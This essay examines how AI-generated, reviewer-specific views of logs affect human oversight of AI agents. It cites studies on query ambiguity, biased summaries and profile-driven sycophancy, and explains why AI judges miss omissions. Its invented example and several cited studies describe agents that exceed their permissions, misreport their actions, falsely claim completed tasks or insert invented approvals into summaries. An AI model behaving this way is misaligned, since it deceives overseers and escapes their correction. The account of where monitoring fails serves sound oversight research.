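# Oversight when every reviewer sees an AI-generated view of the system made for them alone

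## How AI-generated views came into the review of AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means having people judge whether what the system does is acceptable and step in when it is not. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for action. People oversee a system in this sense only if they can tell when it needs to be stopped and are able to stop it.

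Several people usually share the work of overseeing an AI system. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist might correct a faulty report on one patient, a developer might watch for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. All of these people are reviewers, because their job is to judge the system, whether or not they work for the organisation that runs it.

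Reviewers judge a system from its record, which is the stored evidence about it: logs, transcripts, test results and incident reports. For a large AI model, this evidence comes from several sources. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Reviewers mostly look at views of the record, meaning anything on their screen that is derived from it, such as a chart, table, summary or explanation.

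Until recently, a team of designers built a dashboard once and many people used it. Now an AI model can generate a bespoke view for one reviewer at the moment of asking. The view generator consists of the model, its instructions, the queries it runs and the interface components it can use. A change to any of these can change what the reviewer sees, even if the record stays the same.

### More log than anyone can read

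Reviewers depend on AI-generated views because AI systems produce more logs than people can read. An AI agent is a model that plans and acts on its own, using tools. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs programs, and every run leaves a log. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had analysed tens of millions of coding-agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests, triggered alerts that called for human review, which is at most one run in ten thousand.

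According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company had put four automated layers ahead of the human response by October 2026, ranging from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation. OpenAI's alignment blog also describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then group what they find into themes. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A list of these themes is an AI-generated view, and someone who reads only the list sees how the judges grouped the conversations but not the conversations themselves.

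*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is one of the first accounts of how people oversee agents in ordinary work. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers began their oversight before the agent started work, by setting limits on what it could touch and drafting a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning while it ran. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards. They hadn't written it, there was a great deal of it, and after every fix they felt they had to read it all again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

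Under that load they took shortcuts, of which the study describes four:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it then did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed method names, change summaries and the agent's stated reasons.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to check it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

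One developer avoided these shortcuts and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. The paper describes the shortcuts as adaptations to systems that produce more than a person can take in, rather than as laziness. Each shortcut replaces the output with something quicker to read.

For large pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), one developer went further and asked the agent to trace the data through every function call and diagram it, to check that the main parts were in place and properly connected. The diagram was a view made for one reviewer, before any of the products described below reached the market. The developer's wording suggests that the same agent had also written the code, in which case the system under review was generating the reviewer's picture of it.

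The seventeen people were describing their own habits, and most of them were at one well-funded firm, so they are not representative of reviewers in general. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made review easier. Longer tasks produce longer logs, so people reviewing them are probably more tempted to rely on summaries.

### Three ways to generate a view

Generative UI is a user interface (UI) that an AI model composes in response to a request, without a designer laying it out in advance. Developers can build one in at least three ways, which differ in how much they leave to the model.

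The freest approach has the model write a whole web page as code. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version. A Gemini model receives the user's request along with a long set of standing instructions. It can use tools such as web search and image generation, and it returns a single page. Small programs then repair common faults, such as broken scripts and misplaced citations, and the user's browser displays the result. The process can take a minute or two.

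The model's standing instructions shape much of the page it generates. An early set of about 3,000 words forbids long stretches of text, requires interactive features even for simple questions, and tells the model to brainstorm about twelve features and discard the weak ones. It also requires a search to support every factual claim, and it includes the date and, if the user shares it, the user's location. Somebody wrote these rules with a general audience in mind, and nothing on the finished page shows that they exist.

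A stricter method limits the model to a fixed catalogue of components. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) sets out an open format for this. The application keeps a list of components that its developers have approved, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The agent sends a message naming the ones it wants, and the application draws them. According to Google Cloud, the message holds a tree of components and, separately, the values they display. Google's tutorial *Frontend Experiences with ADK and A2UI* uses a catalogue of 18 components and has the user ask an agent about a cloud computing project, "Does anything need my attention?" A reviewer might well ask the same question. The catalogue keeps a remote agent from inserting harmful code into the page, but it doesn't ensure that the agent shows the right information.

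Some systems combine model-written code with ready-made parts. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a specification and a formal map of the interface's screens and states, then writes the page's code using ready-made charts, maps and other parts. For each request, a model also writes a scoring rubric, grades the candidate pages and revises the best one until a page scores 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed. Two people with different questions therefore get pages that a model has graded against different standards.

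The third method ties the view to a database. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) announced Claude Dashboards, in which a user connects a data platform such as BigQuery or Snowflake and asks a question in plain language. Claude pulls the answer from the data, builds the charts and keeps them current. Clicking on any number shows the query behind it, and each chart shows when it was last refreshed. This helps reviewers because anyone who can read the query can check the figure, though the query may still be the wrong one to run. There is a separate dispute over whether review screens should allow only queries that a person has certified beforehand.

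OpenAI has a similar tool, the Data plugin, which builds interactive dashboards and reports from connected business data (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, September 10, 2026). Queries run with the existing permissions of the user's account. Two reviewers with different access could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get different numbers, each correct for the data that reviewer is allowed to see.

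### What the preference studies measured

People like generated pages. Leviathan and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that looked nonsensical or sensitive. For each prompt they compared five kinds of answer: a web page built for the prompt by a freelance developer, the generated page, ordinary chatbot output in markdown (text with headings, lists and tables), the top Google result, and plain text. Two raters judged each pair of answers and could prefer one or neither. The raters saw finished pages, so their ratings did not account for the minute or two of waiting.

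The authors turned the votes into Elo scores, a rating method from chess in which a wider gap means a more lopsided expected result.

| Format | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Page by a human expert | 1800.3 |
| Generated page | 1736.2 |
| Markdown | 1437.7 |
| Top search result | 1352.2 |
| Plain text | 1173.7 |

Raters preferred the generated page to markdown in 82.8% of comparisons and markdown in 13.9%. They preferred the generated page to the human experts' version in 35.3% of comparisons and the experts' version in 50.0%, and rated the two even in the rest. On a second set of 100 prompts, which the researchers chose themselves, raters preferred the generated page to markdown in 90.5% of comparisons.

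Further tests are relevant to the idea of a view generator. Cutting the section on design philosophy from the instructions lowered the score from about 1553 to 1451. The choice of model mattered more. None of the LMArena pages had output errors with Gemini 3, while 60% did with the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with a different system. They wrote 100 queries with a model's help and recruited 428 annotators, with three judging each comparison. The generated interface beat a text-only chat from the same underlying model in 84% of cases, and beat GPT-4o by a smaller margin, 69% to 30%. It received 93.8% of preferences for data analysis and visualisation, the result that matters most for oversight, but only 50% for advanced machine-learning topics.

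All of these numbers measure preference. Raters in the Google study chose the page they liked better, and their scores don't measure whether the pages were accurate or improved anyone's understanding of the subject. Chen and colleagues asked about seven qualities, including clarity, efficiency and looks, but these too were impressions, and the widest margin over the same model's chat was for looks. The tasks were also very different from oversight. Google's second set included "History of tea" and "Which phone is best?", and no rater had to decide whether an AI system was safe to keep running. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), Google's launch announcement, mentions "occasional inaccuracies" in the output. The 82.8% is a good reason to expect reviewers to use generated views once they have them, but neither study tested whether they would review any better.

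### The products in use by late 2026

Google began rolling out AI-generated views on November 18, 2025, with experiments in the Gemini app and, for paying subscribers in the United States, in its search engine's AI Mode. Such views reached a mass audience through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a feature called Intelligent UI arrived for paying users on October 7, 2026, and began to reach free users a day later. ChatGPT now mixes text, visuals and interactive elements to fit the question, and it can choose the format itself, such as showing a chart when the user hasn't asked for one. Claude Dashboards followed on October 8 as a beta on paid plans.

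These are general tools. Anthropic recommends dashboards for quick, exploratory questions, such as ones about weekly sign-ups, but a company that keeps its agents' logs in a supported database can ask about those logs in the same way. Code review is already closer to oversight. Since September 29, 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has offered a review tool in which a person can read a summary of a pull request next to the changes, go through the tool's findings, and ask Codex to explain a section. The summary can contain errors, but the reviewer can check it against the changes.

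Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can be spread across several organisations, so the people who use such tools to review one system may work for different employers. An outside auditor and an employee may well differ in the tools they use, the data they can access and the questions they ask.

### Three reviewers and one coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent for its customers. Over four weeks the agent makes 2,000 runs, and in 60 of them it exceeds its permissions, for instance by changing a file that it had leave only to read. Three people have to decide whether it may stay in use: an outside auditor, the account manager for one of the customers, and the engineering manager whose team operates the agent. The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic. The record contains these weekly figures:

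| Week | Runs | Runs that exceeded permissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 2 | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| 3 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 4 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The account manager's customer had only 150 of the runs but 45 of the 60 violations. In 12 of the 60 violations, the agent misreported what it had done.

Each reviewer opens an AI tool and asks a sensible question. The auditor asks how often the agent exceeds its permissions and gets 3%. The account manager asks how the agent has behaved at her customer and gets 30%. The engineering manager asks whether the problem is going away, and his tool plots a 75% drop, from 24 violations a week to 6.

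All three views are true, and a reviewer who clicked on the number and read the query would find no mistake in it. But the auditor might accept 3% with extra safeguards, the account manager would probably want the agent off her customer's systems that afternoon, and the engineering manager would see a problem that seems to be going away.

His chart is the most misleading of the three. The number of runs also fell by 75%, from 800 to 200, so the agent was doing less work and was no better behaved. The auditor's 3% is an average of 30% at one customer and about 0.8% everywhere else (15 violations in 1,850 runs). The account manager has found the customer with the high rate, but her view covers only 7.5% of the runs and doesn't show whether the agent or this customer's setup is at fault.

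None of the views include the agent's 12 false reports, because nobody asked whether its reports were accurate. Those 12 could easily matter more to the decision than any of the percentages. A developer who checked those runs by skimming the agent's summary of its changes, as some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees did, might have passed all of them.

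## When a generated view is true to the record

The auditor's 3%, the account manager's 30% and the engineering manager's 75% drop all come from one record. What a reviewer sees depends on the record, but also on who asks, what they ask and which software answers. In symbols:

V = g(R, q, p, m, ε)

V is the view and g is the view generator. The five inputs are:

- R, the part of the record that the generator can read for this reviewer
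- q, the question
- p, the reviewer's profile, meaning their role, past conversations and anything else the generator has stored about them
- m, the version of the AI model
- ε, chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random

Two reviewers can count on identical views only if all five inputs match.

### Why the same question can get two answers

In the three-reviewer case, the different questions were enough to produce different views. But two reviewers who type the same question can also get different answers. R differs if one has wider access to the data or asks a day later, after new runs have come in. The profile p differs between almost any two people. The effects of m and ε are easier to overlook.

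In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise scientific texts and counted how often the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 69–73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while no Claude model exceeded 20%. Results also varied with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Two reviewers could therefore do the same thing and still read different accounts of the same incident, one cautious and one sweeping.

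Some of these differences are legitimate. Reviewers who ask different questions should get different answers, and an organisation may have good reasons to limit what an outsider can read. A reviewer's profile is a good reason to use plainer words or more technical detail, but not to reach a different conclusion about the agent. Differences caused by the model version or by chance have no justification. An organisation that has stored all five inputs can vary them one at a time to find out which one made two views differ.

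### Accuracy, sufficiency and equivalence

People can mean three things when they call a view true to the record:

- Accuracy: every statement in the view is true of the record.
- Sufficiency: the view leaves out nothing that would change the decision.
- Equivalence: two views would lead a reasonable reviewer to the same decision.

A faithful view is both accurate and sufficient. Equivalence is a property of a pair of views.

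In statistics, a summary T of data X is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, once you know T, the rest of the data adds no information about θ. Formally, this means P(X | T, θ) = P(X | T). Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased. If the tosses are independent and the coin doesn't change, they only need to keep the number of heads. Given 60 heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, however biased the coin is, so the order adds no information about the bias.

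A summary is sufficient only for a particular question. If the question is whether somebody bent the coin halfway through, the total number of heads is not enough, because the order of the flips matters.

A reviewer needs only enough information to make the right decision. A view is sufficient for a decision if every record that could have produced it calls for the same decision. To test a view, you can try to imagine a different record that would produce exactly the same view but call for a different decision. If you can, the view is insufficient.

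All three views in the worked example are accurate, and all three fail this test.

Most of the 60 violations behind the auditor's 3% happened at one customer, which calls for an investigation there first. The percentage would be the same if the violations were spread evenly over all customers, but that would call for a general safeguard.

The engineering manager's line fell only because the agent was used less, while its weekly violation rate stayed at 3%. The line would look the same if the agent had improved, with its violation rate dropping from 3% to 0.75% over a steady 800 runs a week.

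The account manager would see 30% whether the rate elsewhere was 0.8% or also 30%. Her view may be enough to decide whether to take the agent off her customer's systems today, but not whether anyone should use it.

None of the three views would change if the agent had misreported none of its violations, or all 60 of them, instead of 12.

A small table would do much better than any of the three:

| | Runs | Exceeded permissions | Rate |
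|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager's customer | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All other customers | 1,850 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

With the weekly rate and the 12 false reports added, this would cover most of what the reviewers need. But the overall rate could stay at 3% while the agent was improving on the troubled customer's runs, if that customer's share of the runs was growing. To rule that out, somebody would have to split the weekly figures by customer.

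Two views are equivalent if one reasonable person would make the same decision after seeing either. Using one person removes differences in values and duties, so only the views can explain a different decision. The auditor's and the account manager's views clearly fail this test. The auditor's and the engineering manager's views might well pass, since both support keeping the agent, perhaps with some safeguards. But both leave out the customer with the 30% rate and the false reports, so two reviewers can agree because their views have the same gap.

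Two sufficient views should lead a perfectly logical reader to the same decision, but they may lead actual reviewers to different ones because people also react to wording. "3% of runs exceeded permissions" and "97% of runs stayed within permissions" contain the same information, but the first would worry some reviewers more.

### Five kinds of error and how common they are

Errors can enter a view at several points between the record and the screen. The examples in this table are invented and extend the three-reviewer case.

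| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The calculation doesn't match a clear question | The query skips week 1 and finds 36 violations |
| Ambiguous metric | The question allows several calculations and the model picks one without saying so | "Average violation rate" gives each customer equal weight, however few runs it had |
| Selective emphasis | The statements are true, but their order or tone misleads | The summary opens with the 75% drop and ends with the 30% rate |
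| Over-general wording | The conclusion is broader than the evidence | "The agent rarely exceeds its permissions" |
| Invented detail | Nothing in the record supports the statement | "The customer had approved these changes" |

An accuracy check could in principle catch a wrong query, overly general wording or an invented detail. But a view with an ambiguous metric or selective emphasis can pass the check and still be insufficient.

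#### Wrong queries and wrong charts

Current models rarely write a wrong query when the request is precise. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested two Claude and two GPT-6 models on turning questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On BIRD, a common benchmark, the models answered 49–74% of questions correctly as worded, and 96–100% when given an exact description of the intended query instead. Some of the failures were only a matter of form, such as returning a name instead of an ID number. Still, the gap shows that most failures come from how the question is worded and how the model interprets it.

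Similar problems occur with company databases. Among the failed queries in *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of business questions, 54.6% had a wrong filter, 14.4% covered the wrong scope (such as the wrong reporting period or business unit) and 10.0% combined the numbers wrongly. These percentages don't measure how often queries fail. But a wrong filter is a serious risk in oversight, because the filter determines which runs count as violations, and a query with a wrong filter still returns a plausible number.

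Charts add further steps where a model can go wrong. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding numbers in long documents, calculating with them and plotting the results, and scored each step from 0 to 1. On reports averaging 218 pages, the finished charts scored 0.447 on average for following the instructions and looking right. The numbers the models took from the reports scored only 0.149, and the numbers they calculated scored 0.276. These scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but a chart could clearly look fine and contain the wrong data. Longer inputs made the results worse. With company filings, the score for source numbers fell from 0.385 when models got only the relevant tables to 0.167 when they got the full filings. Many of the models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

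*DV-World* (2026) reports problems with whole dashboards, including charts on the same page whose data disagree. Some also showed raw volumes with nothing to compare them to, as the engineering manager's chart does.

#### Ambiguous metrics

Many ordinary questions leave open how to calculate the answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of two films that each rent for $6, one for two days and the other for six. The average price per day could reasonably be $2.00, if you average the films' daily prices, or $1.50, if you divide the average price by the average number of days.

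The researchers built 204 tests around choices like this. Each test had three requests that differed in only one phrase. One specified the first calculation, one specified the second, and one left the choice open. For the open request, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave both answers in 58% of the tests in which it could compute both. GPT-6 Sol did so in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all the tests, the models mentioned the choice in only 38–70%. A model that left out an answer could usually compute it when asked for it directly.

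One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia had made transactions with a certain bank. Counting rows in the database gives 2,260, and counting each account once gives 55. An agent's log has the same structure if a single run can contain many forbidden edits, so "how many violations were there?" could have two very different answers, depending on whether the view counts edits or runs.

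Averages can be just as misleading. If all the runs outside the account manager's customer came from one other customer, averaging the two customers' rates would give about 15%, not 3%. Xu and colleagues cite a famous economics study that reported slow growth in countries with high public debt. The study gave each country equal weight, regardless of how many high-debt years it had. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, average growth was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

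When the models did state which calculation they had used, the statement matched the query in 99–100% of responses. In a two-step method, the model first decides whether a request leaves a choice open, then answers each version separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this method raised the share of open requests that got every answer by 29–63 percentage points, without reducing precision on clear requests.

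#### Selective emphasis

AI-generated summaries often change the tone of the source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. The study also found that 5.94% of summaries were noticeably closer in content to the beginning of the source than to its middle.

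Few of the changes were complete reversals. In the news interviews, the most common shift was from negative to neutral, in 8.9–13.1% of summaries, but 7.3–8.6% shifted from neutral to negative. A shift from negative to neutral would be especially unwelcome in a summary of incident reports, because it makes a serious incident look routine. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were already old in 2025, and the study measured tone, not whether the changes affected readers' decisions.

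Summaries written by people can also be slanted. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a study of news summaries, found that people framed the story in 31% of their health and science summaries, and that many of the larger models did so more often.

#### Over-general wording

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general. It can also move a finding from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. Dropping the quantity was the most common change.

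Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The models' summaries of full articles had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries by medical experts.

The researchers didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and their newest models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. Still, it would be unwise to assume that later models have fixed this, because the newer models they tested tended to do worse than the older ones. If a view replaces "the agent exceeded its permissions in 3% of runs over four weeks" with "the agent rarely exceeds its permissions", the reviewer gets a verdict without the figure behind it.

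#### Invented detail

Invented details seem to be rarer than the other errors, but a single invented approval can make a violation look authorised. Evidence on this comes from long-running agents, which periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from that. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents tasks with a ledger of what they were allowed to do, then compared their summaries with the ledger. In one example, a person approved renaming something and later withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary still listed it.

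Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries from one small open model and 2.4% from another. For unsupported authorisations, the rates were 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors checked only summaries flagged by a simple filter. At the 1.3% rate, 26 of 2,000 run summaries would contain an unsupported authorisation, in a case with only 60 violations.

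The false approvals also seemed to affect what the agents did next. Replacing them with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu chose this analysis after seeing the results. The drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Invented details also appear in commercial products. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three AI tools that write up medical consultations. Two of them produced notes of physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone.

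### When the profile changes the answer

A reviewer's profile can lead a model to tell the reviewer what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured one form, inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with a claim it should correct or qualify. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Each message contained a doubtful claim.

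The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. The increase was about the same for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9).

Profiles based on real conversations had a larger effect on some models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile raised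 that rate by 45 points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

The full conversations had a much smaller effect, 2 to 12 points, on the three models that the profiles affected. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise the answer may matter more than the information about the user. If so, an operator could reduce the problem by changing the view generator's instructions.

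Neither study asked a model to summarise a log. The users in them made claims or wanted reassurance, and a reviewer who asks a neutral question gives the model less to agree with. But the engineering manager's question, whether the problem is going away, isn't neutral, and his profile would show that his own team operates the agent. A model could favour the answer he hoped for without inventing anything, by plotting the number of violations instead of the rate.

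An organisation can test whether a reviewer's profile changes the view by keeping the record, question and model the same, changing only the profile, and comparing the views. It would have to repeat the test several times with each profile, because some differences will be due to chance.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

A program can check whether the record supports each statement in a view, or whether the view includes each important fact in the record. Most checks are of the first kind, which is easier because the view provides the list of things to check.

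Numbers are the simplest case. The program runs the stored query again and compares the result with the figure on the screen. This catches copying mistakes, but a wrong query will give the same wrong number every time. Having the model write a new query doesn't solve this, because a model can repeat the same misreading of an ambiguous question, as *Asking but Missing* (2026) notes. In 55 of Xu and colleagues' tests, five new queries from the same model covered both possible calculations at most 14 times. When asked to explain its assumptions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 covered both in a single response 34 times.

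A second model can also review the query, but on one benchmark of 2,018 examples, cited in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), the best models correctly judged whether a query had this kind of error only 75.16% of the time.

For text, the usual check is an AI judge, a second model that compares the summary with its source. Fox and colleagues tested eight kinds of judge on 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges gave the flawed note a lower score than the sound one in 79–94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50–63%, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions.

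Omissions are hard to find because missing information leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They are also common, making up 54–86.3% of all errors in three audits of AI-written medical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. But in an earlier experiment with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty in finding them may be specific to AI judges.

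Checking from the record to the view works better. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in each transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A cheaper version detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes. Both versions also failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

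These methods require a way to identify which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI tools became common. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed that it had found an average of 5.6 important omissions per AI-written summary, compared with 3.3 for a method based only on language models. Most organisations lack a comparable archive of human-written reviews of AI agents, so they would have to decide for themselves which facts matter.

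Some automatic graders rate a generated view without checking it against the record. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a panel of simulated users that rates screenshots of generated interfaces for qualities such as usability, trust and transparency. Its scores correlate closely with people's ratings (0.922). But both the people and the panel see only the screenshot, so a well-designed page with wrong numbers could score highly.

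A check against the record can also fail because the record contains false statements. *MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that fail at a task and then report that they completed it. If the log includes such a report, a summary that repeats it will match the log. A checker has to compare the report with what the agent did, such as the files it changed.

That is how it could find the 12 false reports in the three-reviewer case. It would also need "did the agent report its violations truthfully?" on its list of important facts, and different models don't reliably rate the same facts as important. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written grading guide, agreement between two models rose to 0.66.

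## What tailored explanations do to a reviewer's judgment

A faithful view is no use to a reviewer who can't follow it or who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Tailoring should, in theory, prevent both. The auditor has probably reviewed many agents, while the account manager may never have opened a log, so it seems natural to explain the same 60 violations to them in different ways. The argument for doing so has four steps:

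1. Reviewers differ in what they know and in what they have to decide.
2. People understand an explanation better when it fits their knowledge and their task.
3. People who understand a system better make better decisions about it.
4. So each reviewer should get an explanation made for them.

The argument also assumes that a person or program can tell which explanation fits which reviewer. Researchers have tested all of these claims, but mostly one at a time and rarely on people overseeing an AI system.

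### Liking, understanding and deciding

When people say that an explanation works, they can mean four different things:

| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking | People rate how satisfying or helpful the explanation is |
| Felt understanding | People rate how well they understand the system |
| Measured understanding | People take a test with right and wrong answers |
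| Correct decisions | Researchers compare people's decisions with a known answer |

Oversight depends on the last of these, but ratings are much easier to collect. Ratings are not a reliable substitute, because the four outcomes often don't rise and fall together.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people use a system that flagged toxic comments and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its decision. Participants then rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 and took a 12-question test on how the system worked. The ratings had almost no correlation with the test scores (0.014). People who felt they understood the system trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.204), but trust was also almost unrelated to test scores (0.029). A single rating is a crude measure, which would weaken any correlation. Still, a reviewer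 who says a view made everything clear may have understood no more than one who found it confusing.

### Which differences between people matter

Nimmo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people differ enough to justify personalised explanations. They looked at age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted measured understanding. Older people and more open people scored slightly lower. A person ten years older scored about half a point lower out of 15, on average. Age and the five traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that lay users may be more alike than different, and questioned whether personalising explanations to such fine-grained characteristics makes sense.

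This is a good reason not to tailor a view to a reviewer's personality. It is much weaker evidence about tailoring to expertise, because hardly any of the participants were experts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 95% rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4. The gap between the engineering manager and the account manager is probably far wider than that. Everyone also saw the same type of explanation, so the study couldn't show whether another type would have suited some people better.

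Differences in role and skill look more promising. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) cites an experiment with a system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did. It also cites a decision game in which explanations helped only the less skilled players. The first result is about preference, but the second supports the idea that an explanation can help one person and not another.

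### A tutoring system that pushed its explanations

The clearest evidence that tailoring an explanation to a person can help comes from teaching. Bahel and colleagues worked with a program that teaches students to solve constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value must obey a set of rules, as in sudoku. The program gives hints, and students can open as many as six pages that explain why they received a particular hint.

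Conati's group had already found in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) that students with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, paid less attention to these pages. The explanations helped students with low conscientiousness learn more, but not highly conscientious students. Students with both traits were therefore likely to pay less attention to explanations that could help them.

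Bahel and colleagues recruited only such students. In the personalised version, the first page opened automatically next to the hint, and anyone who closed the explanation within 27 seconds got a message asking them to reconsider. The researchers compared 20 students who used this version with 16 who used the original.

The students with the personalised version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. Between tests before and after the session, they made 70% of the possible improvement, while the others made 20%. They also felt they understood the hints better. But they tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing, though the difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that relied only on ratings of the explanations might have dropped the version that taught people more.

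The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it, because it found a large gap between two small groups. It also tested a modest kind of tailoring, since both groups had the same six pages and only the delivery changed. Most of the effect seems to have come from opening the first page automatically, because seven of the ten students who got the warning message dismissed it. All the participants had the same profile, so the study couldn't show whether students with other profiles would have done just as well with the same change. A team that wants reviewers to notice the 12 false reports could put them at the top of everyone's screen without knowing anyone's personality.

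### From understanding to correct decisions

A tutoring system succeeds if the student learns more, but a reviewer also has to decide when to believe what is on the screen. Researchers call accepting incorrect AI advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. In the three-reviewer case, the engineering manager would be overrelying on his view if he accepted its suggestion that the problem was going away.

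In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested whether explanations improve this ability. They asked 208 people to check eight claims each, such as one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict and a level of certainty, and participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half the claims. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and a third got no explanation.

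| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Rated helpfulness (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

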